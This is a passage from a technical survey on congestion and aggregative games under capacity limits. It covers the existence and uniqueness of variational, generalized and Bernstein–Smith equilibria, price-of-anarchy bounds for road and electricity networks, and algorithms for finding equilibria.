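Su and colleagues note that one can read the capacity price as money or as a queueing delay. The same people travel either way, but the benefits can differ greatly. In the example with a capacity of ½, the total net benefit is 1.125 if travellers pay the price, of which the authority collects 1 and the travellers keep 0.125. If they instead face an equally burdensome delay, the total is only 0.125.

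## When equilibria exist and when they are unique

Shadow prices can support an equilibrium only if one exists. To predict the loads, an operator also has to know whether they could differ between equilibria. Both questions have fairly good answers for variational equilibria when players can divide their demand freely and costs are continuous. Without those conditions, even very small games can lack an equilibrium.

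### Finitely many players

Jacquot and Wan show that a variational equilibrium exists if

- each set S_i is nonempty, convex and compact, which here means closed and bounded,
- each player's cost is continuous, and convex in that player's own choice,
- the set A of permitted loads is convex and closed, and at least one profile respects it.

The set Q of feasible profiles is then nonempty, convex and compact too. For smooth costs, the standard proof takes a step from each profile x in Q against the marginal costs, to x − F(x), and maps x to the point of Q nearest to it. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has at least one fixed point x*. Since x* is the point of Q nearest to x* − F(x*), every x in Q satisfies F(x*)·x ≥ F(x*)·x*, which is the variational inequality. If costs have kinks, F(x) is a set of possible slopes, and the proof uses a version of the theorem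 for set-valued maps.

Kinks are common in electricity tariffs. In the tariff Wan and colleagues simulate, the price rises by 0.1 per unit of load up to 500 units, by 0.2 up to 1,000 and by 0.5 after that. The price is continuous even where its slope jumps, so an equilibrium exists. The price curve is also convex, which matters when players are large, because a player's bill x_{i,t} c_t(X_t) is convex in x_{i,t} if c_t is convex and never falls. The bill may not be convex if c_t levels off at high loads.

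The requirement that some profile respects A is easy to overlook. If consumers need 14 units and each of the two time slots has a capacity of 6, no profile respects A, so no equilibrium exists. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every group of players an option with unlimited capacity, such as staying at home.

Every variational equilibrium is also a generalized one, so the same conditions guarantee a generalized Nash equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces such results to a 1952 paper by Debreu and to Rosen. It proves existence when the shared constraints are concave only in each player's own choice. For example, the two-player constraint x_1 x_2 ≤ 1 permits (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) but not the profile halfway between them, so Q is not convex. This extension adds little for games with aggregate constraints. Because the load is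 a sum, a limit that is concave in each player's choice is usually concave in the load too, which makes Q convex.

### A continuum of players

Without an aggregate constraint, a Wardrop equilibrium exists under weak conditions. Jacquot and Wan cite a 1992 result by Kali Rath in which costs have to be continuous but not convex. Their own theorem for variational Wardrop equilibria asks for more: costs must be convex in the player's own choice and continuous in the loads, and the game must be monotone, so that

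∫ (g_θ − h_θ)·(x_θ − y_θ) dθ ≥ 0

for any two profiles x and y with marginal costs g and h.

The difficulty is that a profile is now a function on the interval from 0 to 1, and closed, bounded sets of functions need not be compact. Suppose households alternate between slot 1 and slot 2 along the interval, in ever narrower bands. The loads stay at half and half, but the profiles don't settle down to any profile in which each household uses a single slot. They converge only on average, to the profile in which everyone uses both slots equally. Monotonicity helps because it allows one to rewrite the variational inequality as

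∫ h_θ·(y_θ − x_θ*) dθ ≥ 0 for every feasible y,

where h_θ is the marginal cost at y instead of at x*. The unknown profile x* now appears only linearly, so the condition survives this kind of averaging.

Congestion games are monotone under mild assumptions. The integral splits into two parts. The first, (c(X) − c(Y))·(X − Y), is nonnegative if each unit cost c_t never falls with its load. The second contains only the private benefits u_θ and is nonnegative if they are concave. Under these two assumptions, an equilibrium therefore exists for any mix of households that satisfy the other conditions.

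Existence may not require monotonicity. The loads are only T numbers, so one can look for a fixed point among load vectors by guessing the loads, letting the population minimise its total cost at those loads within the limits, and comparing the new loads with the guess. This seems to work when costs are convex. Uniqueness, however, depends mainly on monotonicity.

### Unique loads and unique shares

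Suppose x and y are both variational equilibria. Each is a feasible alternative to the other, so F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

D = (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0.

Any condition that makes D positive whenever the two profiles differ therefore rules out a second equilibrium. The argument fails for generalized equilibria, because a player at x may be unable to move towards y while the others stay put. That is why the two haulage firms had a range of generalized equilibria but only one variational equilibrium.

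Jacquot and Wan distinguish several strengths of monotonicity. The last column of the table gives conditions that are sufficient for Wardrop equilibrium.

| Property of F | Condition on D | What is unique | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone | D > 0 unless x = y | Every player's choice | Strictly concave private benefits |
| Aggregatively strictly monotone | D > 0 unless X = Y | The loads | Strictly increasing unit costs |
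| Strongly monotone | D ≥ α‖x − y‖², α > 0 | Every player's choice | Private benefits with curvature of at least α |
| Aggregatively strongly monotone | D ≥ β‖X − Y‖², β > 0 | The loads | Unit costs with slopes of at least β |

Rising unit costs make the total load in each slot unique, but not each player's use, because players who care only about price don't mind swapping slots. In the earlier example with a cap of 6 on slot 1, the loads are (6, 4) and consumers pay the same in either slot. If the consumers form two groups that need 5 units each, both groups could use (3, 2), or one could use (5, 0) and the other (1, 4). An operator can ignore this difference when checking limits on the whole grid, but not when checking the limit of a transformer that serves only the first group.

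Private preferences can make the players' shares unique. If player i incurs a quadratic loss ω_i‖x_i − y_i‖² for departing from a preferred choice y_i, F is strongly monotone with α equal to twice the smallest ω_i. The logarithmic benefit mentioned earlier depends only on a player's total use, so together with rising unit costs it determines how much each player uses but not when they use it.

The strong versions also limit the error in the predicted equilibrium when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the true marginal costs differ from F by a vector of length at most η. Adding the inequalities as above, one for each set of costs, gives α‖x − y‖² ≤ η‖x − y‖, so the true equilibrium is within η/α of the predicted one.

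Unique loads don't guarantee unique shadow prices. Suppose the operator in the two-slot example imposes both the cap X_1 ≤ 6 and the floor X_2 ≥ 4. With a fixed total of 10 units, each limit implies the other. Any charge κ in slot 1 and subsidy φ in slot 2 with κ + φ = 4 then support the loads (6, 4), so consumers may pay anywhere from 6 to 10 per unit.

### When players notice their own effect

With finitely many players, F also includes the own-load term x_{i,t} c_t′(X_t). If unit costs are linear, with slopes b_t > 0, this term is helpful. Leaving aside private benefits, which can only increase D if they are concave, one gets

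D = Σ_t b_t [(X_t − Y_t)² + Σ_i (x_{i,t} − y_{i,t})²].

This is positive whenever any player's choice differs, so the variational equilibrium is unique and the shares are fixed as well as the loads.

Wan and colleagues show that this can break down as soon as the slope changes. In their example, two players can each use up to 4 units of a single resource. The unit cost is X up to a load of 4 and 3X − 8 beyond it, so at a load of 4 the slope jumps from 1 to 3. They compare the profiles (3, 1) and (4, 0), which both have a load of 4 and a unit cost of 4. At the kink, both slopes are valid. With a slope of 3 at (3, 1), the marginal costs are

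4 + 3·3 = 13 and 4 + 3·1 = 7.

With a slope of 1 at (4, 0), they are 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 0 = 4. Player 1 uses one unit less in the first profile but has a marginal cost that is 5 higher. Player 2 uses one unit more and has a marginal cost that is 3 higher. So

D = 5·(−1) + 3·1 = −2,

and F is not monotone. For nonatomic players the own-load term is absent, all four marginal costs are 4, and D is zero.

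Smoothing the kink would not help. The profiles (3.01, 1.01) and (3.99, 0) lie on either side of it, where the slopes are well defined, and D is still about −1.9. A rise in the slope raises a large player's marginal cost more than a small player's, and this can outweigh the effect of the large player's lower use.

A negative D removes the proof of uniqueness, but there could still be only one equilibrium. To see uniqueness itself fail, suppose each player in this example values the next unit at 10 − x_i. At a load of 4, a player who uses more pays 4 + 3x_i for each extra unit, while a player who uses less saves only 4 + x_i. Nobody wants to change as long as

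4 + x_i ≤ 10 − x_i ≤ 4 + 3x_i,

which means that x_i is between 1½ and 3. Every split of the 4 units that gives each player between 1½ and 2½ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, without any aggregate constraint. If each player were instead a population of tiny consumers with the same preferences, there would be only one equilibrium, with 18/7 units for each population.

Wan and colleagues note that the equilibrium is known to be unique in one special case with parallel resources. They also show that multiple equilibria matter less in large games. If the slopes of the unit costs stay between fixed positive bounds, the difference between the loads of any two variational equilibria, divided by the number of players, I, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√I.

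### Costs that jump

All these results assume continuous costs. Without continuity, a Wardrop equilibrium may not exist, as in a two-road example of the kind that Michael Florian and Donald Hearn used. One unit of traffic is split between road 1, which takes half an hour up to a load of ½ and an hour and a half beyond it, and road 2, which always takes an hour. If road 1 carries ½ or less, drivers on road 2 want to switch to it, and if it carries more, its own drivers want to leave, so no split is an equilibrium.

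A load of exactly ½ on road 1 is a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium, because any group that moved there, however small, would trigger the jump in cost. But if road 1 already takes an hour and a half at a load of exactly ½, its drivers leave at that load, and at any lower load a small group has room to join, so there is no equilibrium of this type either. The cost at a jump must therefore be the lower of the two values, a property called lower semicontinuity. A capacity of the form X_a ≤ M_a has this property, because a road that is exactly full is still within its limit.

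Existence is easy to prove for ordinary roads with capacities. Graf and Harks explain that Beckmann's function Φ is continuous and the feasible flows form a closed, bounded set, so Φ has a minimum on that set, and every such minimum is a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium. When the cost of one road depends on traffic elsewhere, there may be no such function to minimise. Bernstein and Smith proved existence more generally for bounded, lower semicontinuous costs that are also "regular". Costs are regular if a small group moving from route p to route q faces the present cost on the arcs that the routes share, and the highest cost that arbitrarily small changes in the flow could produce on the arcs that only q uses.

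### Trains with a fixed number of places

Timetabled transit violates this condition. In the model of Harks and colleagues, where only the room at the moment of boarding counts, the timetable fixes the journey time τ_p of each route p. A feasible flow f* is an equilibrium exactly when

Σ_p τ_p (f_p − f_p*) ≥ 0 for every f in M(f*),

where M(f*) contains the flows that a group can reach from f* with one permitted switch. If a group of size ε moves from route p to route q, the sum is ε(τ_q − τ_p), so the condition means that no permitted switch leads to a faster route. Some of the alternatives in this quasi-variational inequality overfill a train further down the line, so they are not even feasible flows. The proof by Brouwer's theorem therefore doesn't carry over.

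Harks and colleagues instead turn the capacities into costs that jump. Boarding costs nothing if the train has room for its passengers on the next stretch, and otherwise costs M, a number larger than any journey time. Every passenger has an outside option that costs less than M, such as travelling by car, so nobody boards an overfull train in equilibrium. With these costs, the equilibria of the transit model are exactly the Bernstein–Smith equilibria.

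The irregularity arises when passengers leave a train and board it again. Suppose a slow train with a capacity of one unit is full of passengers who ride it all the way. If a small group of them instead takes a faster train for the first part of the trip and changes to the slow train at a later station, they can board because they fill the places they vacated at the start. The regularity condition does not subtract the vacated places, so the train counts as full.

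Harks and colleagues introduce a weaker condition, which requires only that any flow that passes this cruder test is also a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium. To prove that an equilibrium exists, they approximate the jumping costs from below by continuous ones. Each continuous version has a Wardrop equilibrium, and since the possible flows form a compact set, some sequence of these equilibria converges. By lower semicontinuity, the limit passes the cruder test, so under the weaker condition it is a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium.

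Timetabled transit meets the weaker condition. Any alternative route has a variant in which the passenger stays on the present route until the last point the two routes share, then follows the alternative. The variant arrives at the same time as the alternative and is available whenever the alternative is, because it requires no new boarding before that point, so it is enough to check the variants. After leaving the present route, a variant never uses a stretch of a train on which the passenger already has a place, so the crude test gives the right answer. An equilibrium therefore exists for every timetable and every set of vehicle capacities.

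### Players who cannot split their demand

If each player must put one indivisible unit on a single road or route, the set of profiles is finite and not convex. Existence is nevertheless easy to prove. Rosenthal's potential for a profile with n_t players on resource t is

Φ = Σ_t [c_t(1) + c_t(2) + ... + c_t(n_t)].

When one player switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. A feasible profile with the lowest Φ among all feasible profiles is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium. Any switch that respects the limits leads to another feasible profile, where Φ is no lower, so the player who switches doesn't gain. This argument holds for any aggregate constraint, convex or not, as long as at least one profile satisfies it.

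The argument requires all players to have the same size. Suppose one firm has a single lorry, another has two lorries that must stay together, and they share four stretches of road. Stretches 1 and 4 each cause a 10-minute delay when all three lorries use it. Stretches 2 and 3 each cause a 20-minute delay when two or more lorries use it. The small firm needs either stretches 1 and 2 or stretches 3 and 4, and the large firm needs either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

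| Small firm uses | Large firm uses | Delay for small firm | Delay for large firm | Who wants to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 10 | 30 | Large firm |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 20 | 20 | Small firm |
| 3 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 30 | Large firm |
| 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 20 | 20 | Small firm |

In every row at least one firm wants to switch, so the firms cycle. An aggregate constraint can stop the cycle and create an equilibrium. If stretch 1 has a capacity of two lorries, the profile in the first row becomes infeasible. The small firm in the last row can then no longer switch to stretches 1 and 2, so that row becomes a generalized Nash equilibrium.

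The circle arises because each choice uses two stretches. When every player chooses just one of several parallel roads, an equilibrium exists even for players of different sizes, provided some profile is feasible. If we list the players' costs in each feasible profile from highest to lowest, the profile whose list comes first in dictionary order, with smaller numbers first, is an equilibrium. Suppose a player could lower their cost by switching roads. The players left on the old road would have costs no higher than before, and everyone on the new road would have a cost below the switching player's old cost. The new list would then come earlier in the order, which is impossible.

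Even finding a feasible profile can be hard. Suppose each appliance must run in one of two slots, and each slot has capacity for exactly half their total size. Appliances of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 fit, with the 3s in one slot and the 2s in the other, but three appliances of size 4 don't. Deciding whether a given set of appliances fits is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. If appliances could split their use between the slots, checking feasibility would be a simple linear programme.

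Finite games without shared constraints always have an equilibrium if players can randomise, but random choices can violate hard limits. If a road has room for one car and two drivers each choose it independently with probability ½, they exceed its capacity a quarter of the time.

### Traffic that moves through time

In models that follow cars through the day, the feasible set may not be convex, even when players can split freely and costs are continuous. In the earlier example from Graf and Harks, where two roads lead to a third, the third road stays within its limit only when everyone takes road 1 or everyone takes road 2.

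Suppose cars arrive at a rate of 2 for two hours and all take road 1, which lets them out at a rate of 1. The queue grows by one unit an hour, so a car that arrives after t hours waits t hours, and the four units of traffic wait 4 hours in total. The variational inequality compares this total with the total if everyone took road 2 at its present waiting times, which are zero because road 2 is empty. The present flow therefore violates the inequality, and by symmetry so does the flow with everyone on road 2.

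Graf and Harks refute the existence claim that came with the 2011 definition. The proof of that claim assumed that the feasible set is convex. Their counterexample is a larger version of this network in which drivers also choose when to leave and the third road has a small slack ε. Every feasible flow still puts at most 4ε of the 4 units on one of the two roads. Moving everyone to that road appears to cut the total delay from at least 4 − 8ε to at most 12ε. This is an improvement if ε is below ⅕, so no feasible flow then solves the inequality.

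The network can still have a stable state. If drivers may switch only when every limit still holds afterwards, both flows in the simple example are equilibria, because a small group that switched would break the limit on the third road.

Graf and Harks prove that equilibria exist whenever the feasible set is convex and travel times depend continuously on the flow in a suitable sense. A cap on the number of cars that may enter each route per hour keeps the feasible set convex, because the average of two permitted flows is also permitted. A cap on the number of cars present on a road may not, because that number depends on delays elsewhere.

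To handle such caps, they replace the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of excess, which each driver incurs on entering a road that is over its cap. This penalized game has an equilibrium for every λ, and as λ grows, a sequence of these equilibria converges to a flow that respects the caps. In this flow, no driver has a quicker alternative route with spare capacity on every road at the moment of entry. Roads that the alternative shares with the driver's current route before the two diverge are exempt and may be full. This exemption removes the artificial states that arose on the full bridge.

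The proof requires that every traveller always has some route with room, and that capacities never fall over time. Graf and Harks give examples of what can happen when these conditions fail. In one, three groups of drivers share a network. The first group can take a direct road or a quicker route, and the other two have only one route each. If any of the first group took the quicker route, they would delay the second group, which would then reach a road with limited capacity at the same time as the third, and together they would overfill it. The only feasible flow therefore keeps the first group on the direct road. But its drivers could switch to the quicker route without breaking any limit on that route, so if they need to consider only those limits, there is no equilibrium.

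Falling capacities cause a problem in an even simpler network. Suppose a tunnel must be empty at two o'clock, and everyone who could enter it would still be inside then. The only feasible flow sends all drivers along a slower road. The tunnel has room when they pass its entrance, so if they check for room only on entry, they all want to use it and this flow is not an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium if they must check for room over the whole time they would spend inside.

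The penalty method does not work for the dynamic version of Bernstein–Smith equilibrium. In another example from Graf and Harks, the equilibria with penalties converge to a flow in which a central road is full and some drivers avoid it. An upstream queue determines how fast cars reach that road, so a few more drivers could gain by joining the queue without increasing the number of cars on the full road during the time in question. The limit flow is therefore an equilibrium if drivers can switch only to a road that already has spare capacity, but not if they can switch whenever the road would still be within its limit afterwards.

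## How inefficient equilibria become under capacity limits

An equilibrium can waste a lot of time. The usual measure of this waste is the price of anarchy, the total cost of an equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that the limits permit. In Pigou's two-road example it is 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 when roads have no capacity limits and delays are linear, of the form q_a X_a + r_a with nonnegative q_a and r_a. This bound holds for networks of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations.

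A capacity limit sometimes removes the inefficiency, as a limit of ½ on road 1 does in Pigou's example. In a larger network, however, some travellers may fill the roads with limited capacity in a way that leaves others with a very long detour.

### Half the traffic on the slowest road

In an example by Correa and colleagues, one unit of traffic travels from A to D. Two narrow roads, A–B and C–D, each have a capacity of ½ and a travel time in hours equal to their load. Two wide roads, B–D and A–C, always take one hour. A link from B to C takes no time, and a direct road from A to D takes M hours, where M is more than 2.

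| Route | Hours | Traffic in the bad equilibrium | Traffic in the best flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| A–B–D | 1½ | 0 | ½ |
| A–C–D | 1½ | 0 | ½ |
| A–D | M | ½ | 0 |

Both flows put a load of ½ on each narrow road, so those roads have the same travel times in both. The total travel time is (M + 1)/2 hours in the bad equilibrium and 3/2 hours in the best flow. The ratio of the two is (M + 1)/3, which grows without bound as M grows. With M = 29, the bad equilibrium's total is ten times that of the best flow.

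The bad flow is a capacitated user equilibrium because every route except A–D contains a full road. It is also a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium because no small group from the slow road can get onto a narrow one. Each traveller on A–B–C–D takes up a place on both narrow roads, which keeps somebody else on the slow road. Moving to A–B–D would free one of these places but make the traveller's trip half an hour longer.

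No tolls make this state an equilibrium. To keep travellers on the slow road from switching to A–B–D or A–C–D, the toll on each narrow road would have to be worth at least M − 3/2 hours. Travellers on A–B–C–D pay both tolls, so their cost would be at least 1 + 2(M − 3/2) = 2M − 2, which is more than M, and they would switch to the slow road. By contrast, a toll worth half an hour on each narrow road makes the best flow an equilibrium.

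### Why the variational equilibrium does better

Correa and colleagues prove that the variational equilibrium has the same worst-case guarantee with capacity limits as without them. With linear delays, its total delay is at most 4/3 of the optimum, whatever the capacities.

Let X* be the loads of the variational equilibrium and X those of any other feasible flow. The total cost of X is C(X) = Σ_a c_a(X_a)X_a. Now hold each road's cost at its equilibrium level and write

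C*(X) = Σ_a c_a(X_a*)X_a.

For the equilibrium itself the two totals agree, so C*(X*) = C(X*). The variational inequality then becomes

C(X*) ≤ C*(X) for every feasible X.

With linear delays, C*(X) = Σ_a (q_a X_a* + r_a)X_a. The only term that mixes the two flows is X_a*X_a. Since (X_a − X_a*/2)² cannot be negative,

X_a*X_a ≤ X_a² + (X_a*)²/4.

Putting this into the sum gives

C*(X) ≤ Σ_a (q_a X_a + r_a)X_a + ¼ Σ_a q_a(X_a*)² ≤ C(X) + ¼C(X*).

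Combining this with the variational inequality gives C(X*) ≤ C(X) + ¼C(X*), so C(X*) ≤ (4/3)C(X). Choosing the optimum for X completes the proof.

Capacities matter only in the variational inequality, which compares X* with flows that satisfy the same limits. The bad equilibrium violates this inequality because, at its travel times, the best flow would take 3/2 hours in total, less than the equilibrium's own total of (M + 1)/2.

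### Delays that rise more steeply

For other delay functions, Correa and colleagues replace the quarter by a number β that depends on the shape of the delay. Suppose a road has an equilibrium load v and a delay c(v). Then β is the largest possible value of

z(c(v) − c(z)) / (v c(v)),

where z is any other load on that road and v can also vary. The same steps give C(X*) ≤ C(X) + βC(X*), so the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). For polynomials of degree n with nonnegative coefficients, β is n/(n + 1)^(1 + 1/n).

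| Degree of the delay function | β | Largest price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 2.151 |

Roughgarden had found the same values for networks without capacities. His proof requires differentiable delays and a convex total delay on each road. The proof by Correa and colleagues requires only that delays are continuous and never fall with load.

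Two parallel roads are enough to reach these values. For degree 4, let road 1 cost X_1⁴ and road 2 always cost 1, with one unit of traffic. At equilibrium, everyone takes road 1, for a total cost of 1. A planner would put 67% of the traffic on road 1 and reduce the total to 0.465. The equilibrium total is 2.151 times as high.

The US Bureau of Public Roads delay formula has degree 4, but an explicit capacity makes its efficiency guarantee much tighter. If the load cannot exceed the capacity in the formula, at most 0.15/1.15 of the travel time depends on the load, so β is at most 0.535 × 0.15/1.15, or about 0.07. The total travel time at the variational equilibrium is then at most 7.5% above the optimum, not counting time in queues.

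Even without capacities, equilibria in real networks are usually better than the worst case. *Selfish versus Coordinated Routing in Network Games* (Stier-Moses, 2004) cites several studies of realistic road and telecommunication networks in which equilibria are about 10% worse than the optimum.

### Twice the traffic

When delays rise very steeply, the ratio can be too large to be informative. If the delay is X_1¹⁰⁰ on road 1 and 1 on road 2, the total delay at equilibrium is about 18 times the optimum. Correa and colleagues therefore also compare the variational equilibrium with a planner who must route twice the traffic on roads with the same delay functions but twice the capacity. The planner's total delay is never lower than the equilibrium's.

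To see why, let X now be the loads of any flow that carries the doubled traffic. On every road,

X_a c_a(X_a) ≥ X_a c_a(X_a*) − X_a* c_a(X_a*).

The inequality holds when X_a is at least X_a* because delays do not fall with load. It also holds when X_a is smaller, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. Summing over the roads gives C(X) ≥ C*(X) − C(X*). The flow X/2 carries the original traffic within the original capacities, so the variational inequality gives C*(X/2) ≥ C(X*), and hence C*(X) ≥ 2C(X*). Therefore C(X) ≥ C(X*). The capacities need not double, as long as the roads can carry twice the traffic.

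### Other limits, and time lost in queues

These proofs don't depend on the network or on the limits being capacities. Correa and colleagues point out that practically all their results hold for any convex set of permitted loads, including sets defined by minimum loads or ramp limits. In the earlier example with 10 units of electricity in two time slots, the equilibrium without limits costs 80 and the optimum 75.5. The ramp limit X_1 − X_2 ≤ 2 lowers the equilibrium cost to 76, the lowest cost it permits, so the price of anarchy is 1. If the two loads had to be equal, the cost would be 80 and the price of anarchy would still be 1, because only one split would be permitted. The price of anarchy compares the equilibrium only with the best loads the limits permit, so it leaves out any cost the limits themselves add.

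Since the variational equilibrium meets the bound, the best equilibrium does too. The best equilibrium can also be better than the variational one. In the earlier example of two groups that share an arc, the variational equilibria take 4 hours in total, while the best equilibrium takes 3¾ hours.

Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2003), in *Selfish routing in the presence of side constraints*, independently obtained the bound of 4/3 for linear delays under very general constraints. Their abstract applies it to "the routes chosen by selfish network users", which seems to contradict the example with the slow road. But according to Stier-Moses, they define equilibrium by the same variational inequality, so their theorem does not cover the bad equilibrium either. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos use a different proof and allow limits on the flow along whole routes. Their report dates from November 2003,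 three months after the working paper by Correa and colleagues.

The bound counts travel time at the equilibrium loads, but not the time drivers may lose queuing at a full road. Suppose 1.1 units of traffic can use a one-hour road with capacity 1 or a ten-hour road without a limit. These times are constant, so the variational equilibrium is optimal, with a total of 1 + 0.1·10 = 2 hours. If a queue enforces the capacity, the queue grows until the short road also takes ten hours, and the total is 1.1·10 = 11 hours. With a longer detour and a smaller excess of traffic, the ratio between the two totals can be arbitrarily large.

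### Finitely many players

With finitely many players, the choice between generalized and variational equilibrium can matter just as much. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) studies players who divide one limited resource, such as bandwidth or energy. If each player's benefit depends only on their own share, a variational equilibrium gives the highest total benefit because it matches the outcome of a market with a single price. A generalized Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily inefficient, since a player who hardly values the resource may hold all of it.

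The two households in the wrong time slots are another example, this time with costs. If electricity costs each household 10 cents, their total cost, including the inconvenience, is 2.20 euros, compared with 0.20 euros if they swap slots. But having many equilibria does not always cause waste. For the two haulage firms, every division of the short road gives the same total travel time, because the total depends only on the load.

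Kulkarni also shows that even a variational equilibrium can be arbitrarily inefficient if players benefit from each other's shares. Suppose player 1 gains 1 cent from each unit they receive, while player 2 gains 2 cents from each unit they receive and 1 euro from each unit player 1 receives. The variational equilibrium gives everything to player 2, for a total benefit of 2 cents per unit, although giving everything to player 1 would yield 1.01 euros per unit. Kulkarni considers a reserve price as a partial remedy, since it keeps out players with little interest in the resource.

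Congestion harms other players instead of helping them, and with linear costs a finite bound is still possible. Let x* be a variational equilibrium of a game in which players care only about the cost of the resources, and let y be any jointly feasible profile, with loads X* and Y. The variational inequality now includes the own-load terms, so

C(X*) ≤ Σ_t [c_t(X_t*)Y_t + q_t Σ_i x_{i,t}*(y_{i,t} − x_{i,t}*)].

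Each product in the inner sum is at most y_{i,t}²/4, so the inner sum is at most Y_t²/4. Combining this with X_t*Y_t ≤ (X_t*)²/3 + 3Y_t²/4 gives C(X*) ≤ C(Y) + C(X*)/3. The variational equilibrium therefore has a total cost at most 3/2 times the optimum under any convex aggregate constraint. This is only an upper bound, and in Pigou's example with two firms and no capacity limit, the equilibrium cost is less than 4% above the optimum.

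### Charging cars and batteries

Much of the work on efficiency in energy games studies finitely many players, each with their own limits. *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games* (Deori, Margellos and Prandini, 2016) assumes a price that is linear in total demand and draws each car's constraints at random. As the number of cars grows, the equilibrium cost approaches the optimum. *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) drops the randomness and includes ramp limits, but these too apply to each car separately. It considers prices of the form αX_t^k, where X_t includes demand from sources other than the cars, and the total cost includes the bill for that demand. The excess of the equilibrium cost over the optimum then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of cars.

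Such prices do better than the general bound because Beckmann's function Φ is then the total cost divided by k + 1, so the same loads minimise both. This holds regardless of whose limits they are, so a variational Wardrop equilibrium would still have the lowest possible cost under a limit on the total load. If the price has another form, such as one with a fixed part, Paccagnan and colleagues show that the inefficiency may persist however many cars there are. For general prices, they obtain the same values as for road traffic, plus a term that vanishes as the number of cars grows.

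Some recent papers do include shared limits. *Multi-Agent Receding Horizon Games Framework for Autonomous Market Participation* (2026) models a finite coalition of energy assets that import power through one metered connection. Each asset's cost depends only on its own plan, and the paper equates the variational equilibrium with the coalition's cheapest plan. For a maximum on total imports, this follows from the variational inequality. But the market also sets a minimum purchase, so imports must be either zero or at least that minimum. The set of permitted loads is then not convex, and the variational inequality argument no longer applies. The cheapest plan is still a generalized Nash equilibrium, because an asset that lowered its own cost by changing only its own plan would also lower the total.

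In a charging game from *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026), finitely many players compete for a limited total capacity and pay a price that rises with total demand. The game can have infinitely many generalized equilibria, so a guarantee for the variational equilibrium would not apply if the players reached a different one.

*Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies finitely many households that buy surplus energy, store it and sell it later. Prices are fixed in advance, and a household that would overload the grid faces a prohibitive penalty. The paper measures welfare by how much surplus energy reaches consumers. With two time steps and rising prices, every equilibrium delivers at least half of the maximum possible amount, and no better guarantee exists.

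A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose batteries 1 and 2 charge through the same line at noon, and batteries 2 and 3 discharge through another line in the evening. Each line can carry one unit. If battery 2 stores a unit, it uses up both lines, and batteries 1 and 3 must stay idle. If they each store a unit instead, the grid delivers twice as much. Battery 2 blocks the others in the same way as the travellers on A–B–C–D, who occupied two scarce roads at once.

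Krogmann and colleagues find that with T time steps, where T is more than two, no choice of prices guarantees any fixed share of the optimum, even if groups of up to T − 2 households can coordinate. If groups of up to T − 1 can coordinate, the optimum is at most T times what an equilibrium achieves. Equal prices at all times make the optimal plan an equilibrium, since no household gains or loses by trading, but for the same reason leaving every battery idle is also an equilibrium.

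## Algorithms for finding an equilibrium

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to let players respond to one another until nobody wants to change. Under an aggregate constraint this can fail even with two players.

The two haulage firms each send 2 units between the same towns and share a short road with capacity 2. Suppose neither uses the short road at first. Each firm would then prefer to send both its units over it, and may do so as long as the other stays off it. If both switch at once, the load is 4, twice the capacity. Since the other firm is now using all the capacity, each firm withdraws, and in the next round both return.

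If the firms take turns, they never exceed the limit, but the process stops as soon as firm 1 has taken the whole road. The resulting split, (2, 0), is the most unequal generalized Nash equilibrium. If the two households in the wrong time slots take turns, neither can move, because the other slot is full.

Even without limits, the loads may never reach an equilibrium if everyone switches to the best response to the latest prices. Consider the earlier example, where small consumers place 10 units in two slots with prices X_1 and X_2 + 6. At loads of (5, 5), slot 1 is cheaper, so all 10 units move there. The prices become 10 and 6, and everyone moves to slot 2. The loads then alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and never reach the equilibrium (8, 2). *Dynamic Control of Agents playing Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (Grammatico, 2016) notes that researchers introduced methods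 with small, gradual steps to overcome this failure.

### When one convex programme is enough

If the players' marginal costs F are the gradient of a convex function E, a single minimisation of E over the jointly feasible profiles gives a variational equilibrium. Standard solvers also return the multipliers of the limits, which are the shadow prices. For road traffic with nonatomic drivers, E is Beckmann's function Φ.

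Whether such a function exists depends on a symmetry: player j's use must affect player i's marginal cost exactly as much as i's use affects j's. For two players who share a resource with unit cost c_t, these effects are

c_t′ + x_{i,t} c_t″ and c_t′ + x_{j,t} c_t″.

They agree for all choices only if c_t″ = 0, that is, if the unit cost is linear. In that case E is Φ plus ½ b_t x_{i,t}² for each player and resource, where b_t is the slope. For the haulage firms,

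E = ½X² + ½(x_1² + x_2²) − 4X,

and its minimum subject to X ≤ 2 is the equal split (1, 1). With curved prices, players who notice their own effect on the load usually have no such function, and one has to solve the variational inequality itself.

The textbook method takes a small step against the marginal costs and then returns to the nearest feasible profile. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* that this is awkward under a shared limit, because finding the nearest feasible profile can be a separate optimisation problem in every round, and no player can solve it without knowing what the others do.

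### An outer loop for prices

Paccagnan and colleagues avoid this step by replacing the shared limits with shadow prices, so each player only has to respect the individual set S_i. Beforehand, each player needs to know only their own costs, their individual limits and how their use counts towards the shared limits GX ≤ b. The central operator sets the prices and sees only the loads and the shared limits.

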